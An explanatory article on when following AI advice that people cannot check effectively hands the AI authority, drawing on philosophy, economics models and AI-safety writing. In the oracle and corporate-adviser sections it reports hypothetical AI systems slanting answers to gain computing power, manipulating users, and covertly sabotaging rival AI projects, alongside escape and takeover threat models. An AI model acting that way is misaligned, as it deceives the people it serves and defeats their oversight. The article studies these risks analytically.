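# When Following AI Advice That People Cannot Check Amounts to Giving the AI Authority

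## Advisory AI and the argument that it can hold power

An advisory AI is an artificial intelligence system that is permitted only to give answers or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. A program that proposes a driving route or a plan for a company is advisory as long as somebody else does the driving or makes the decision. An AI that acts also carries out its conclusions, for example by steering the car or placing the trade. Advisory AI looks safer because a person can reject any recommendation that seems wrong before it takes effect.

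Since the early 1990s, several authors have doubted that a person who adopts recommendations they cannot judge is much of a safeguard. They argue that such a person adds nothing to the decision, so the adviser settles the matter as fully as it would under delegation. Delegation here means giving an AI or a person the recognised right to make a decision and have it carried out. The dispute is about who has control, so it can arise even when the advice is excellent.

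### Oracles and tools

Writers on AI safety have two older names for advisory AI, with slightly different meanings. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were concerned that a superintelligent system, far beyond human ability, would have great power to steer the future towards goals that might be flawed. Nobody had found a general solution to that problem, so they examined this narrower design and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

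An oracle AI can do harm even if it only answers questions. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives two hypothetical examples. An oracle whose goal is accuracy might slant its answers to get more computing power, accepting some errors now so that it can be more accurate later. An oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible might manipulate its users into asking easy ones.

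Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that this way of picturing the problem overlooked ordinary software such as Google Maps. As Karnofsky (2012) describes it in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate, from an existing set of data, which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then executes that action, while a tool tells its user what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. Watson, the program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, can run in either mode, since it can speak its answer or list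 its candidate answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky insisted that a tool is not an oracle. The oracles he had read about either had hostile goals and were kept in a box, or had goals carefully designed to make them want to answer helpfully. A tool, as he conceived it, has no goals. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no reason to deceive anyone about the ranking. This difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about an AI's motives, but less to the question of who controls the outcome, because oracles and tools are both "advisory AI" and leave the last step to a person.

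Much of Karnofsky's case rests on the summary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the research group that Karnofsky was criticising, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that some answers come with no explanation that a person could verify. He also asked, at a technical level, "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He wrote that he had thought about this at some length and had not made much progress on saying it precisely.

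### What the person in between is for

The simplest reason to think an advisory AI holds no power is that people can refuse its advice. For example, a bad route from a navigation app harms nobody until someone drives it, and the driver may notice that a bridge on the route is closed.

Advisory AI also appeals to people who write rules. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steve Byrnes (2019) proposed that AGIs should do nothing except output pixels onto a screen. An outside auditor would have at least a chance of verifying compliance with such a rule. Rules for AIs that act would have to limit the size of their effects, and Byrnes expected that limit to be blurry and unenforceable. He also argued that if an acting AI is built to ask permission first, a rogue employee can delete the part that asks. Turning a pure oracle into an acting system would probably take more work, though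 he was unsure how much. Byrnes assumed that the oracles would be honest. His post states the case clearly, but he added a note in 2022 that it no longer reflects his thinking.

A commenter on the post accepted that the rule draws a bright line but doubted that it does much, since people who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. This is a good objection, because Byrnes's rule limits the machine's output to pixels on a screen but doesn't restrict how the person reading them makes decisions. That person can study a recommendation for a month or approve it unread. The rule therefore permits rubber-stamping, which is approving a recommendation without any evaluation that could have led to refusal.

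### From intensive care to the company boardroom

The worry about rubber-stamping predates the debate over oracles and tools by two decades. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn raised it in 1992 in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*, an essay that Weckert (2007) reprints in *Computer Ethics*. They argued that only a being with intentions can be morally responsible, and that computers conceivable at the time had none, so good design should make clear to users that they are responsible. In their view, design can fail by weakening users' sense that they are the ones acting, or by making the system itself seem to be an agent.

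Friedman and Kahn's main example was APACHE, short for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, an InformationWeek article by a former employee of APACHE's maker, describes the software as measuring how severely ill adult intensive care patients were and predicting outcomes such as death and length of stay. Friedman and Kahn discussed it as a model, not yet in clinical use, for determining when to withdraw life support. They compared a closed-loop system, which would determine that treatment should stop and then switch off the machines, with a consultation system, which would only make recommendations and leave the decision to staff. Some of APACHE's developers wanted it used only for consultation, and wrote that "computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions" because such decisions often depend on much besides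 physiological data.

Friedman and Kahn described how consultation, which seems to solve the problem, could fail to do so. In their scenario, APACHE performs well and the staff who use it come to trust it. Its recommendations gain authority in the medical community, and acting on them becomes normal practice and somewhat automatic. Even an experienced physician then finds it hard to object, because challenging a recommendation means challenging the medical community that has accepted it. The consultation system has in effect become a closed-loop one, even though nobody has connected APACHE to the life support machines.

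All of this is a thought experiment. The closest thing to evidence in the essay is an experiment in which Jenkins simulated a failure at a nuclear power plant and gave the operators an expert system, a program that encodes specialist knowledge. Although the operators had been taught the program's limits, they expected it to take account of failures in the cooling system that no one had entered. This shows people overrating a program in a simulator, which falls well short of showing that a profession can become unable to reject a program's advice. Friedman and Kahn suggested involving future users in the design, as a project on hospital record-keeping had done with nurses. This might well help the nurses who take part, but it is less clear how it would help a physician who arrives years later, when following the program is already established practice.

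The physician in this story can still judge the recommendation. She may know perfectly well that it is wrong for her patient, but the consequences of saying so stop her. When Sotala and Yampolskiy applied the example to advanced AI, under the heading "Oracles will become authorities", they added other obstacles. They wrote that people in the loop might lack the "time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence, or confidence" to verify an oracle's advice. People who lack time or intelligence cannot check the advice, while those who lack motivation or confidence could check it but don't. An institution can do something about the second problem by changing whom it blames, but no change of incentives will let a person check a plan that is beyond human comprehension.

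Sotala and Yampolskiy drew on other authors for two further cases. In the first, officials often follow procedure to the letter to avoid blame for the outcome, and following an AI's every recommendation would protect them even better. In the second, some military robots try to detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust the robot, one could describe them as carrying out its orders, and mounting a gun on it would only remove the formality of having a human pull the trigger. That description assumes that the soldiers have stopped looking for themselves, and Sotala and Yampolskiy offer no data on whether they have. From these cases they concluded that even an AGI that only advises needs an explicitly safe design. They still considered oracles safer than freely acting AGIs and listed them among the more promising approaches for the medium term.

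Their survey also contains a separate objection, easily confused with this one, that advisory AI will not stay advisory. Owners of an oracle will feel pressure to let it act, because a rival who removes the human gets faster decisions, as high-frequency traders already do. The objection about authority applies even if the AI does stay advisory and nobody ever removes the human or breaks the rule about pixels.

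Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, listed separate ways in which an AI might come to act autonomously. It might escape. Its owners might release it for profit, on principle, out of misplaced confidence or in desperation. Or it might stay contained and end up "effectively in control anyway", which he thought especially likely once it had worked for a while and gained a reputation as trustworthy. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, called this outcome "confined but effectively in control" and illustrated it with an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

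The staff in Sotala's company may be obeying out of good judgement as well as fear, because an employee who overrules an adviser with a perfect record is probably making a mistake. Karnofsky had himself suggested something similar on a small scale, that programmers could let a tool skip particular steps of human review when it proposed to collect new data, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. Skipping review looks like sensible engineering in his example and like a loss of control in Sotala's. The main differences are how much is at stake and whether anybody chose to drop the review.

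Sotala also sketched how the corporate case might end in catastrophe. Google starts to base its product launches and strategy on an adviser AI's recommendations, and grows more powerful as a result. Nudged by the adviser, it takes increasingly questionable actions, and by then society cannot stop it. The adviser also writes code that people find hard to understand, which detects and quietly sabotages other groups' AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. Sotala presents this as one possible combination of risk factors and does not estimate its likelihood. The code doesn't quite fit the word "advice", because a program that staff install without understanding keeps acting after their one decision to run it, whereas a memo does nothing until someone acts on it.

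### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its examples, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. On some important matters, AI recommendations are beyond what people can evaluate.
2. People follow these recommendations anyway.
3. An adviser that people follow without evaluation controls the outcome as a delegate would.
4. So, on these matters, an advisory deployment confers the same control as delegation.

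Step 1 is a claim about ability and step 2 is a claim about behaviour, and either could be true in one hospital and false in another. Both must also be true of the same recommendations. People who accept opaque advice about which film to watch but resist opaque advice about switching off a ventilator do not support the argument. The APACHE story supports step 2 much better than step 1, since its physician could have evaluated the recommendation. No experiment can settle step 3, the equivalence claim, without some prior view of what control is. The claim relies on a distinction between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what is decided. A defender of AI tools can dispute the claim by arguing that a program with no aims does not control an outcome in the way a delegate does, even if the outcome depends entirely on the program.

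None of the four steps depends on the AI having bad intentions. If the argument works, it applies equally to an adviser that wants exactly what its users want. How much people should mind such an adviser holding power is a separate question.

Step 1 can be false even when an adviser is much better at a task than the people it advises. Karnofsky called Google Maps far more intelligent than he was at planning routes, but he could review its proposed route and ask for another if he disliked it.

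Critics of the argument have three main replies. The first is that partial checks are enough. People who cannot fully evaluate a recommendation can still put the same problem to several AIs and look for inconsistent answers, a precaution that Sotala and Yampolskiy include in their survey. The chance of being caught may leave the adviser with much less control than step 3 assigns to it. The second reply is that a good record justifies trust. People who have compared an adviser's past recommendations with their results, or tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, are no longer following it blindly, even when they cannot assess its latest recommendation. The third reply disputes step 1, holding that designers can build an AI that supports its recommendations with reasons people can check, much as Karnofsky expected a tool to show the user its calculation.

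## Authority on paper and authority in fact

The equivalence claim compares an adviser whom people always follow with someone who has the right to decide. Testing it requires a definition of authority that advice could fail to meet. One of the oldest comes from *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes set out to separate advice from orders. He thought people often mistook advice for orders because both can take the form "do this".

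### Counsel and command

In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a command as an instruction given "without expecting other reason than the Will of him that sayes it". Counsel comes with a reason, which is the benefit to the person who hears it. In one of Hobbes's examples from the Bible, Jesus tells his disciples to untie an ass and her colt and bring them to him. This is a command, because the disciples' reason for going is that their master wants the animals. "Repent, and be baptized" is counsel, because it benefits the people who repent.

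Hobbes held that counsel creates no obligation, since anyone who ignores it harms only himself, but that a person who promises to follow counsel turns it into a command. He also thought that a good counsellor must have no interests that conflict with those of the person he advises, and should explain his reasoning so that this person can see what the action would lead to.

Advice that nobody can check fits neither the definition of counsel nor that of command well. In Sotala's imaginary corporation, where the AI adviser has never been wrong, managers consult it for the company's benefit, as people consult any counsellor. But a manager who cannot follow its reasoning can adopt a particular recommendation only because the adviser made it, and in this respect she is like someone under command. She has not promised to obey, however, and follows the advice out of habit. For Hobbes that difference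 is decisive, because a habit of following counsel creates no obligation. The difference matters less for who controls the company, since managers can follow the adviser as reliably out of habit as they would if they had promised to.

### When another's judgement replaces one's own

While Hobbes looked at what the speaker offers, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), concentrated on the reasoning of the person who obeys. Suppose two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over money, and the arbitrator weighs the considerations on both sides and gives a ruling. If the two then weigh the same considerations again, counting the ruling as just one more, they have missed the point of going to arbitration. The ruling has to replace the reasons the arbitrator already took into account. Raz held that all authoritative directives work like this, and he called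 the reasons they give pre-emptive.

Raz's test of when the replacement is justified is the "normal justification thesis". It holds that a person normally has legitimate authority over others if those others are likely to follow the reasons that already apply to them better by accepting the person's directives as binding than by weighing the reasons themselves. Someone can therefore have authority over some people but not others. Raz allowed that a government might have authority on drug safety over most citizens but not over an expert pharmacologist, who can judge the matter without its help.

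A patient whose diagnostic program recommends an operation may treat the recommendation as strong evidence and weigh it against her dread of surgery and a second doctor's doubts. This is advice in the ordinary sense, because she is still weighing the reasons herself. Or she may stop weighing and book the operation because the program recommended it. The recommendation then replaces her own weighing, as the arbitrator's ruling does for the parties, which fits Raz's account of how a directive enters a follower's reasoning.

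The match is incomplete, because authorities in Raz's sense also claim a right to obedience. A diagnostic program comes with no such claim, and a patient who ignores it is at worst unwise. The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses this kind of case to object to Raz in *Authority and Reasons* (2010). An expert's superior knowledge may give people excellent reason to do as the expert says without giving the expert any standing to demand it. If Darwall is right, an adviser could pass Raz's test and still be only an adviser. This barely weakens the argument about AI, because its third step concerns control over outcomes and doesn't require a duty to obey.

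Raz's test implies that following unchecked advice is not always a mistake. Suppose the program diagnoses better than the patient could, and she does better by following it. Her inability to judge the matter well is part of what justifies her deference, so it can hardly also be what is wrong with it. The program's authority can then be legitimate, and the remaining objection is that nobody has acknowledged it. A hospital that says the program decides will have to settle which cases it decides and who answers for its mistakes. If the hospital says the program only advises, it can end up performing the same operations without settling either question. It also has less reason to find out whether patients do better by following the program, and the authority is legitimate only if they do.

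Raz later made an exception in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Choosing a spouse is plausibly one such matter, so even an adviser with superb judgement would lack legitimate authority over it.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. People can give this kind of power to a computer, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". He still saw a persuasive case for removing the human override from computer-driven cars if computers drove much more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever humans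 overrode them. The only decision he would never leave to computers was what people's basic goals and values should be, because there is nothing more basic by which to judge that choice.

Moor's "power" is formal authority. An advisory AI has none, however great its ability, so his remark about delegation does not cover it. His distinction between two senses of making a decision is more applicable. The narrow sense covers only selecting a course of action, while the broad sense also includes investigating and evaluating the options. An official who signs a recommendation without reading it has made a decision in the narrow sense at most, and the computer has done all the investigation and evaluation.

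### A model of who decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, observed that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. At each level, the people with the right to decide may know less than those below them. In their model, the gap between formal and real authority comes from this difference in information.

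A principal, such as a chief executive, employs an agent to find and propose a project. Several projects are possible, and at first neither party can tell them apart. For each party, at least one project is so bad that they would not choose blindly. Doing nothing yields zero. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth a·B to her on average, where a, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their aims agree. She learns the value of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of him, with probability e.

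Suppose she keeps the right to decide. With probability E she is informed, picks her own best project and gains B. With probability 1 − E she is uninformed. If the agent is informed, he then proposes his favourite, she approves it, and she gains a·B on average. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of the effort that each puts into finding out, her expected gain is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B.

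Suppose instead that she delegates. With probability e the agent is informed and carries out his favourite, whatever she knows. Otherwise he has no project of his own and accepts hers if she has one. Her expected gain is

e·a·B + (1 − e)·E·B.

Suppose the right project is worth 100, the agent is informed nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and a is 0.8. A principal who is informed half the time (E = 0.5) gets, on average, 50 + 36 = 86 if she keeps the right to decide and 72 + 5 = 77 if she delegates it. The table gives the results for other values of E.

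| Chance that the principal is informed (E) | Gain if she keeps the right | Gain if she delegates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 74.8 | 73 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 77 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 82 | 18 |

Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves E·e·(1 − a)·B. The right to decide has value only when both parties are informed and their aims differ, because that is the only case in which its holder overrules a proposal that would otherwise have gone ahead.

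In the row for E = 0, the equivalence claim holds exactly. The two arrangements lead to the same outcome in every case, not just on average. If the agent is informed, his favourite project goes ahead under either arrangement, and if he is not, no project does. An observer who saw only which projects went ahead could not tell who held the right to decide.

However, the formulas measure the principal's gains, and equal gains do not always mean equal control. If a is 1, so that aims agree completely, the difference in her gains is zero at every value of E. When E is 0.5, for example, she gains 95 whether or not she delegates. But the agent's proposal decides the outcome in 45% of cases if she keeps the right to decide (those in which she is uninformed and he is informed) and in 90% if she gives it away. When E is 0, his proposal decides the outcome in 90% of cases under both arrangements. The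 equivalence claim needs this comparison of who decides the outcome, rather than the comparison of gains.

### What the equality assumes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal always approves the agent's proposal because the agent's preferred project benefits her on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. They point out in a footnote that different payoffs would change the result. If one of the projects the agent might prefer would lose her money, and she doesn't know which, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not that one. Her formal authority then protects her even though she has learned nothing on her own, but only if he can give her evidence that she can verify. An AI adviser whose worst recommendations could be ruinous is closer to the case in the footnote than to the main model, so the power to refuse or dismiss it may be quite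 valuable to someone who cannot check its advice.

The agent in the model also admits when he knows nothing. In that case he would rather recommend inaction than a random project, which might be terrible for him too. An AI that gives a confident recommendation whether or not it has found anything would violate this assumption, and a principal at E = 0 could not identify the one case in ten where the agent was guessing.

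Aghion and Tirole were most interested in effort, which the simple formulas leave out. An agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, so delegation raises e, and a principal may gain by giving up a right she could have used. This advantage disappears at E = 0, because she never overrules the agent anyway.

The principal's effort matters too. In the example, learning everything raises her gain from 72 to 100, a difference of 28. If the agent improves until e and a are both 0.99, the difference is only about 2. A principal whose time is valuable will therefore check less as her adviser gets better, without being lazy or gullible. Aghion and Tirole find that having many subordinates or a short deadline also reduces checking. If the deadline is short enough and their aims are close enough, the principal approves at once without looking. E can therefore be zero because she can't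 understand the proposal or because looking into it isn't worth her time. The model gives the same equality in both cases, but in the second she could still look if the stakes rose.

Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, to preserve their initiative on the rest. They distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, since the superior knows she would have chosen differently and lets the proposal through anyway.

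### Putting an AI in the model

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) were the first economists to add an AI to this model, and they gave it the opposite role. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the AI finds out for the principal which project suits her, while a human employee has aims of his own. They worry that the employee will "fall asleep at the wheel" as the AI improves. In some conditions the principal does best with an AI that is less reliable than the best one available, because the employee then stays alert. In the basic version of their model, they assume that the AI's aims match the principal's, which may not be true of an advisory AI.

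An AI adviser may also do more than the agent in Aghion and Tirole (1997), who proposes one project and waits for an answer. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that a system which proposes the menu of options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park adds that a company using a commercial model cannot change how the vendor trained it to fit the vendor's chosen values. The company therefore delegates judgement to a system whose recommendations the vendor has already limited, which Park calls stacked delegation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the vendor helps set *a*, and the company may not know its value.

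To test for such limits, Park used 20 business decisions with two options each and compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it. This is evidence of how rigid the advice is, but Park did not measure whether managers would have followed it.

An AI system can influence a decision before there are any options to choose from. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that AI systems help to define what a decision is about, for instance by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. A welfare officer with the final say over a list ranked by predicted cost has a real right to decide, but somebody else has already framed the question. Aghion and Tirole's informed principal sees every project and its value,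 whereas the officer could study every case on the list carefully and never learn who would have been on it under another definition of need.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures how far a person complies with an adviser rather than whether the person is informed. At each step, with probability ε, the person does what the adviser directs, and otherwise they act as they would have without it. At ε = 0 the adviser is an oracle in a box that affects nothing. At ε = 1 it is "a direct agent acting through the human", which is the equivalence claim again. Oberman proves that raising ε never reduces the adviser's power and never increases what the person can secure by their own choices, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done. He measures the person's power by what they could guarantee against the worst possible messages,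 so even a benevolent adviser whose authority Raz would call legitimate counts as powerful.

Oberman also lets compliance grow with use. After each exchange it becomes

(1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and no fading, a person who starts out fully independent is following 65% of the advice after ten exchanges. Oberman's illustration is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. Nobody in this story decides to delegate anything.

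Oberman calls the growth rule a caricature, but what the model leaves out matters more here. It omits the driver who sees an odd turn on the screen, guesses that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. It also omits anyone who rejects a recommendation because it is bad, since the chance of complying at any moment does not depend on what is recommended. At ε = 1 the person would follow any recommendation. The model therefore assumes rubber-stamping at its endpoint, and Oberman's proof cannot show that real users ever reach it.

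An adviser with no formal authority can also shift control from one person to another. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who can consult an AI in private. Asking the board for help makes her look less able and raises the risk that it will replace her. An AI that solves some problems for her gives her less reason to ask. Shareholders want the board to keep hearing about problems, so they appoint a friendlier board that is less likely to dismiss her. The board's control over the executive therefore weakens, even though the AI makes no decisions and has no goals of its own.

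### Sorting real and proposed cases

Workplaces already combine formal and real authority in several ways. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, found that in healthcare the systems worked as assistants, and one participant said that the human was "still the gold standard". If the staff there really do judge each output, the AI has neither formal nor real authority. In finance, authority over the consequential decision was openly delegated to the system, and employees had to explain the result to customers. In management, the AI's output became the default directive for workers. One compared the system to a new manager and said that a person now came in once a week to check that staff were following it.

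Defaults of this kind are hard to classify as advice or authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two ways of using the same AI recommendations. In one, staff can question them and a human manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, they become default assignments, and employees must justify any override. These employees still have the right to depart from the recommendation, so the AI remains advisory on paper. But because only an override requires justification, a busy employee with a mild doubt will probably let the default stand, even when she is quite able to judge it.

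Organisations can also make the opposite error and credit a computer with a decision that people made. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. People had chosen to cut a fifth of the staff, and to do it by seniority, so they held the real authority even though they passed the blame to the computer.

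Albania may have given an AI formal authority without real authority in September 2025. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a "minister" for public procurement and promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which suggests that he kept the legal power that normally comes with the title. Reuters reported at the time that the government gave no details of any human oversight.

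Who holds real authority over the tenders depends on how officials use Diella, whatever its title. The officials hold it if they write the criteria and choose among the bids themselves, but if they sign whatever ranking the system produces, the system holds it, as an adviser would. Aghion and Tirole suggest ways of identifying who has real authority in an organisation, such as looking at whom the decisions benefit or counting how often superiors overrule a proposal. They warn that the count needs correcting, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A procurement office that accepted every ranking might have stopped checking, or it might have tuned the system until it ranked bids the way the officials wanted, in which case the perfect record of approval would be a sign of their control.

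## What it means to be unable to check a recommendation

The first step of the argument is that people cannot evaluate some AI recommendations. Whether this is true depends on what counts as evaluating, because a recommendation may be impossible to check in one way and easy to check in another. Suppose a computer has ranked the bids for a new road, and an official has to decide whether to accept the ranking. She could go through the reasoning behind it. She could predict for herself what would happen if the top bidder won. She could award the contract and see how the road turns out. Or she could find out how reliable the ranking system is, without looking at these bids at all.

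### Four kinds of check

To check the reasoning, a person must know the subject, and the argument must be short enough to read. The adviser must also show its reasons, which none of the other checks requires. Checking mainly takes up the reader's time. At 300 pages a day, the official could read a 30-page justification in a morning, but one of ten million pages would take her about 90 years.

People can predict the result of following a recommendation without knowing the adviser's reasons. A driver who doesn't know how a navigation app works can look at the map and see that the blue line ends at her house. People do need a way to forecast the result that doesn't depend on the adviser, such as their own knowledge, a simulation or a small trial. This can take seconds or, for a new medicine, years of laboratory work by specialists.

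Looking at the result usually takes the least skill, since anyone can see whether a road has potholes. But by then the official has spent the money. She also learns little if the result takes decades to appear, or if it has so many causes that she can't tell what her choice of bidder contributed.

Checking the reliability of the source requires statistics more than engineering. An official who knows nothing about asphalt can count how many of the system's earlier top-ranked choices finished on time, provided there were enough of them. But the count can't help the official tell a good ranking from a bad one produced the same morning, because it is the same for both. An official who approves a ranking because of the count is therefore deferring to the system, perhaps reasonably.

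In this argument, a recommendation is checkable when the people deciding can tell, with the time and skill they have, whether following it would serve their aims. Before they act, they can judge a particular recommendation only by its reasoning or its predicted result. If they can assess neither, seeing the actual result can make up for this, provided that mistakes do little harm and they will face the same decision again.

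### Five recommendations

The table gives rough estimates of what each check would take for five kinds of recommendation.

| Recommendation | Reasoning | Predicted result | Actual result | Reliability of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Billions of move sequences, of which a strong player can follow a few | Minutes with a second chess program | Hours, though one move rarely explains a win or loss | Cheap, from thousands of past games |
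| A protein design | Mostly unreadable, even for a biochemist | Hours with prediction software, weeks or months in a laboratory | Years of trials in patients | Earlier designs that a laboratory has tested |
| A drug dose | Minutes for a pharmacist | Minutes, using published dose ranges | Hours to weeks, at the patient's risk | An audit of past doses |
| A mathematical proof | Hours to years for a specialist | A few test cases, which can refute the theorem but seldom prove it | None, unless a counterexample turns up | Unnecessary if the reader can follow the proof |
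| A national economic policy | Days, but the assumptions are in dispute | Months of modelling, with forecasts that disagree | Years, with no second copy of the country for comparison | Few comparable cases |

The drug dose is the easiest of the five to check, but only for someone with the training and time to do it. A pharmacist can recalculate it from the patient's weight and kidney function. The patient can't, and perhaps neither can a junior doctor at four in the morning with six other patients waiting. Whether the dose can be checked therefore depends as much on who is on duty as on the AI.

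Economic policy is difficult for a different reason, which is that people can understand a recommendation and still be unable to check it. A minister may understand every sentence of a ten-page memo recommending lower tariffs. But the memo's conclusion depends on how firms and voters will respond, and the minister may have no idea whether that forecast is right.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* uses the chess and protein examples to argue against Karnofsky's hope that a tool would show users its calculation. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, and the player asks why. The only complete answer is a search tree, which branches from the current position into possible moves, then into the replies to each of those, and so on through billions of sequences. A formula estimates how good the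 position is at the end of each branch. The pawn move comes out best because of how all these estimates combine, and the program contains no shorter reason. A grandmaster might supply one, for example that the move frees a bishop, but that would be her own reason, and it could be wrong in exactly the positions where the program searches further ahead than she can.

In the other example, an oracle recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A DNA sequence determines a chain of amino acids, which folds into a shape that determines much of what the protein does. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could not even verify for themselves that the chain would fold as predicted, which is a much smaller claim than that the protein would cure cancer.

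The protein example dates from 2012, and part of it is now easier to check. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately, so a biochemist can get a second opinion on the protein's shape the same day. She can't follow AlphaFold's reasoning either, but she can compare its past predictions with shapes that laboratories have measured. She can also make the protein and measure its shape herself. But finding out whether the protein cures cancer still takes trials in patients.

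Whether people can check a recommendation also depends on what the adviser claims. It may be easy to check that a plan works but practically impossible to check that it is the best one. Yudkowsky mentions the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Anyone can check that a proposed 20-move solution works by turning the cube, but to check that no shorter solution exists, they would have to rule out every shorter sequence of moves.

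### Plans that people can carry out only once

Yudkowsky made a more general case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. It appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group Karnofsky had criticised under an earlier name. Points 28 to 30 concern checking.

"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" argues in point 28 that an AGI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they would not, and that they can't check all the possibilities it examined or foresee everything its output would cause. Point 29 adds that reading the output carefully doesn't solve this, because its effects depend on the real world, which people only partly understand.

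Point 30 applies this to what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a step large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people knew how to take such a step, they wouldn't need an AI to plan it, so the AI's plan must use something they don't know, at least the fact that its actions lead to the world they want. Yudkowsky infers that people could not work out all the plan's results from their own knowledge. He concludes that if an AI's output is powerful enough to save the world, people cannot check it before acting on it.

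People can often check a solution they could never have found, so the inference is weaker than it looks. Someone who has failed to solve a Rubik's Cube for years can check a solution in a minute. Yudkowsky answers that if people can fully understand a plan's effects, the AI that produced it must be much weaker than they are in that domain, since even a human of equal intelligence could fool them. He compares people who receive an AGI's plan to thirteenth-century people shown the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were entirely correct, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because it uses laws of physics they don't know.

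However, they could stand in front of a working air conditioner and feel the cold air. People can easily check the result even if they can neither follow the reasoning nor predict what the machine will do. Yudkowsky wouldn't think this solves the problem, because he thinks the first serious mistake with a dangerous AI will be the last. Nobody can try a pivotal act a thousand times and keep the version that works. Point 30 is therefore most convincing about plans that people can carry out only once, and much less so about plans they can test on a small scale or reverse.

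Points 28 and 29 also set a very high standard by requiring knowledge of every possibility and every consequence. Most decisions, such as an engineer's approval of a bridge, require only knowing that the important consequences are good, and people can sometimes know that about a plan they only partly understand. The higher standard is appropriate when a single overlooked consequence could be fatal.

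*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight team members on Yudkowsky's list. Point 28 was among the points they agreed with most, and point 30 was among the most divisive. On point 29, one member accepted that people can't evaluate consequences directly but thought they might manage it by evaluating the AI's reasoning. Another agreed strongly with Yudkowsky, adding that in many important domains consequences are usually hard to observe or to trace to their causes. A third rejected point 30, writing "verification easier than generation".

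### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had replied to Yudkowsky in much the same way in 2022. He wrote that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research. Elsewhere he wrote that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. It is also easier, he wrote, for people to tell that a piece of software is useful to them than to write it. If AI advice resembles these cases, people could ask for plans that they could never devise and still judge what they get.

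Some of the confidence in this view comes from computer science. Suppose a school has to fit 200 exams into 15 time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. Checking a proposed timetable is easy, because somebody can look at each pupil's exams for clashes. Finding one that works may be much harder, since there are 15²⁰⁰ ways to assign the exams, a number with 236 digits.

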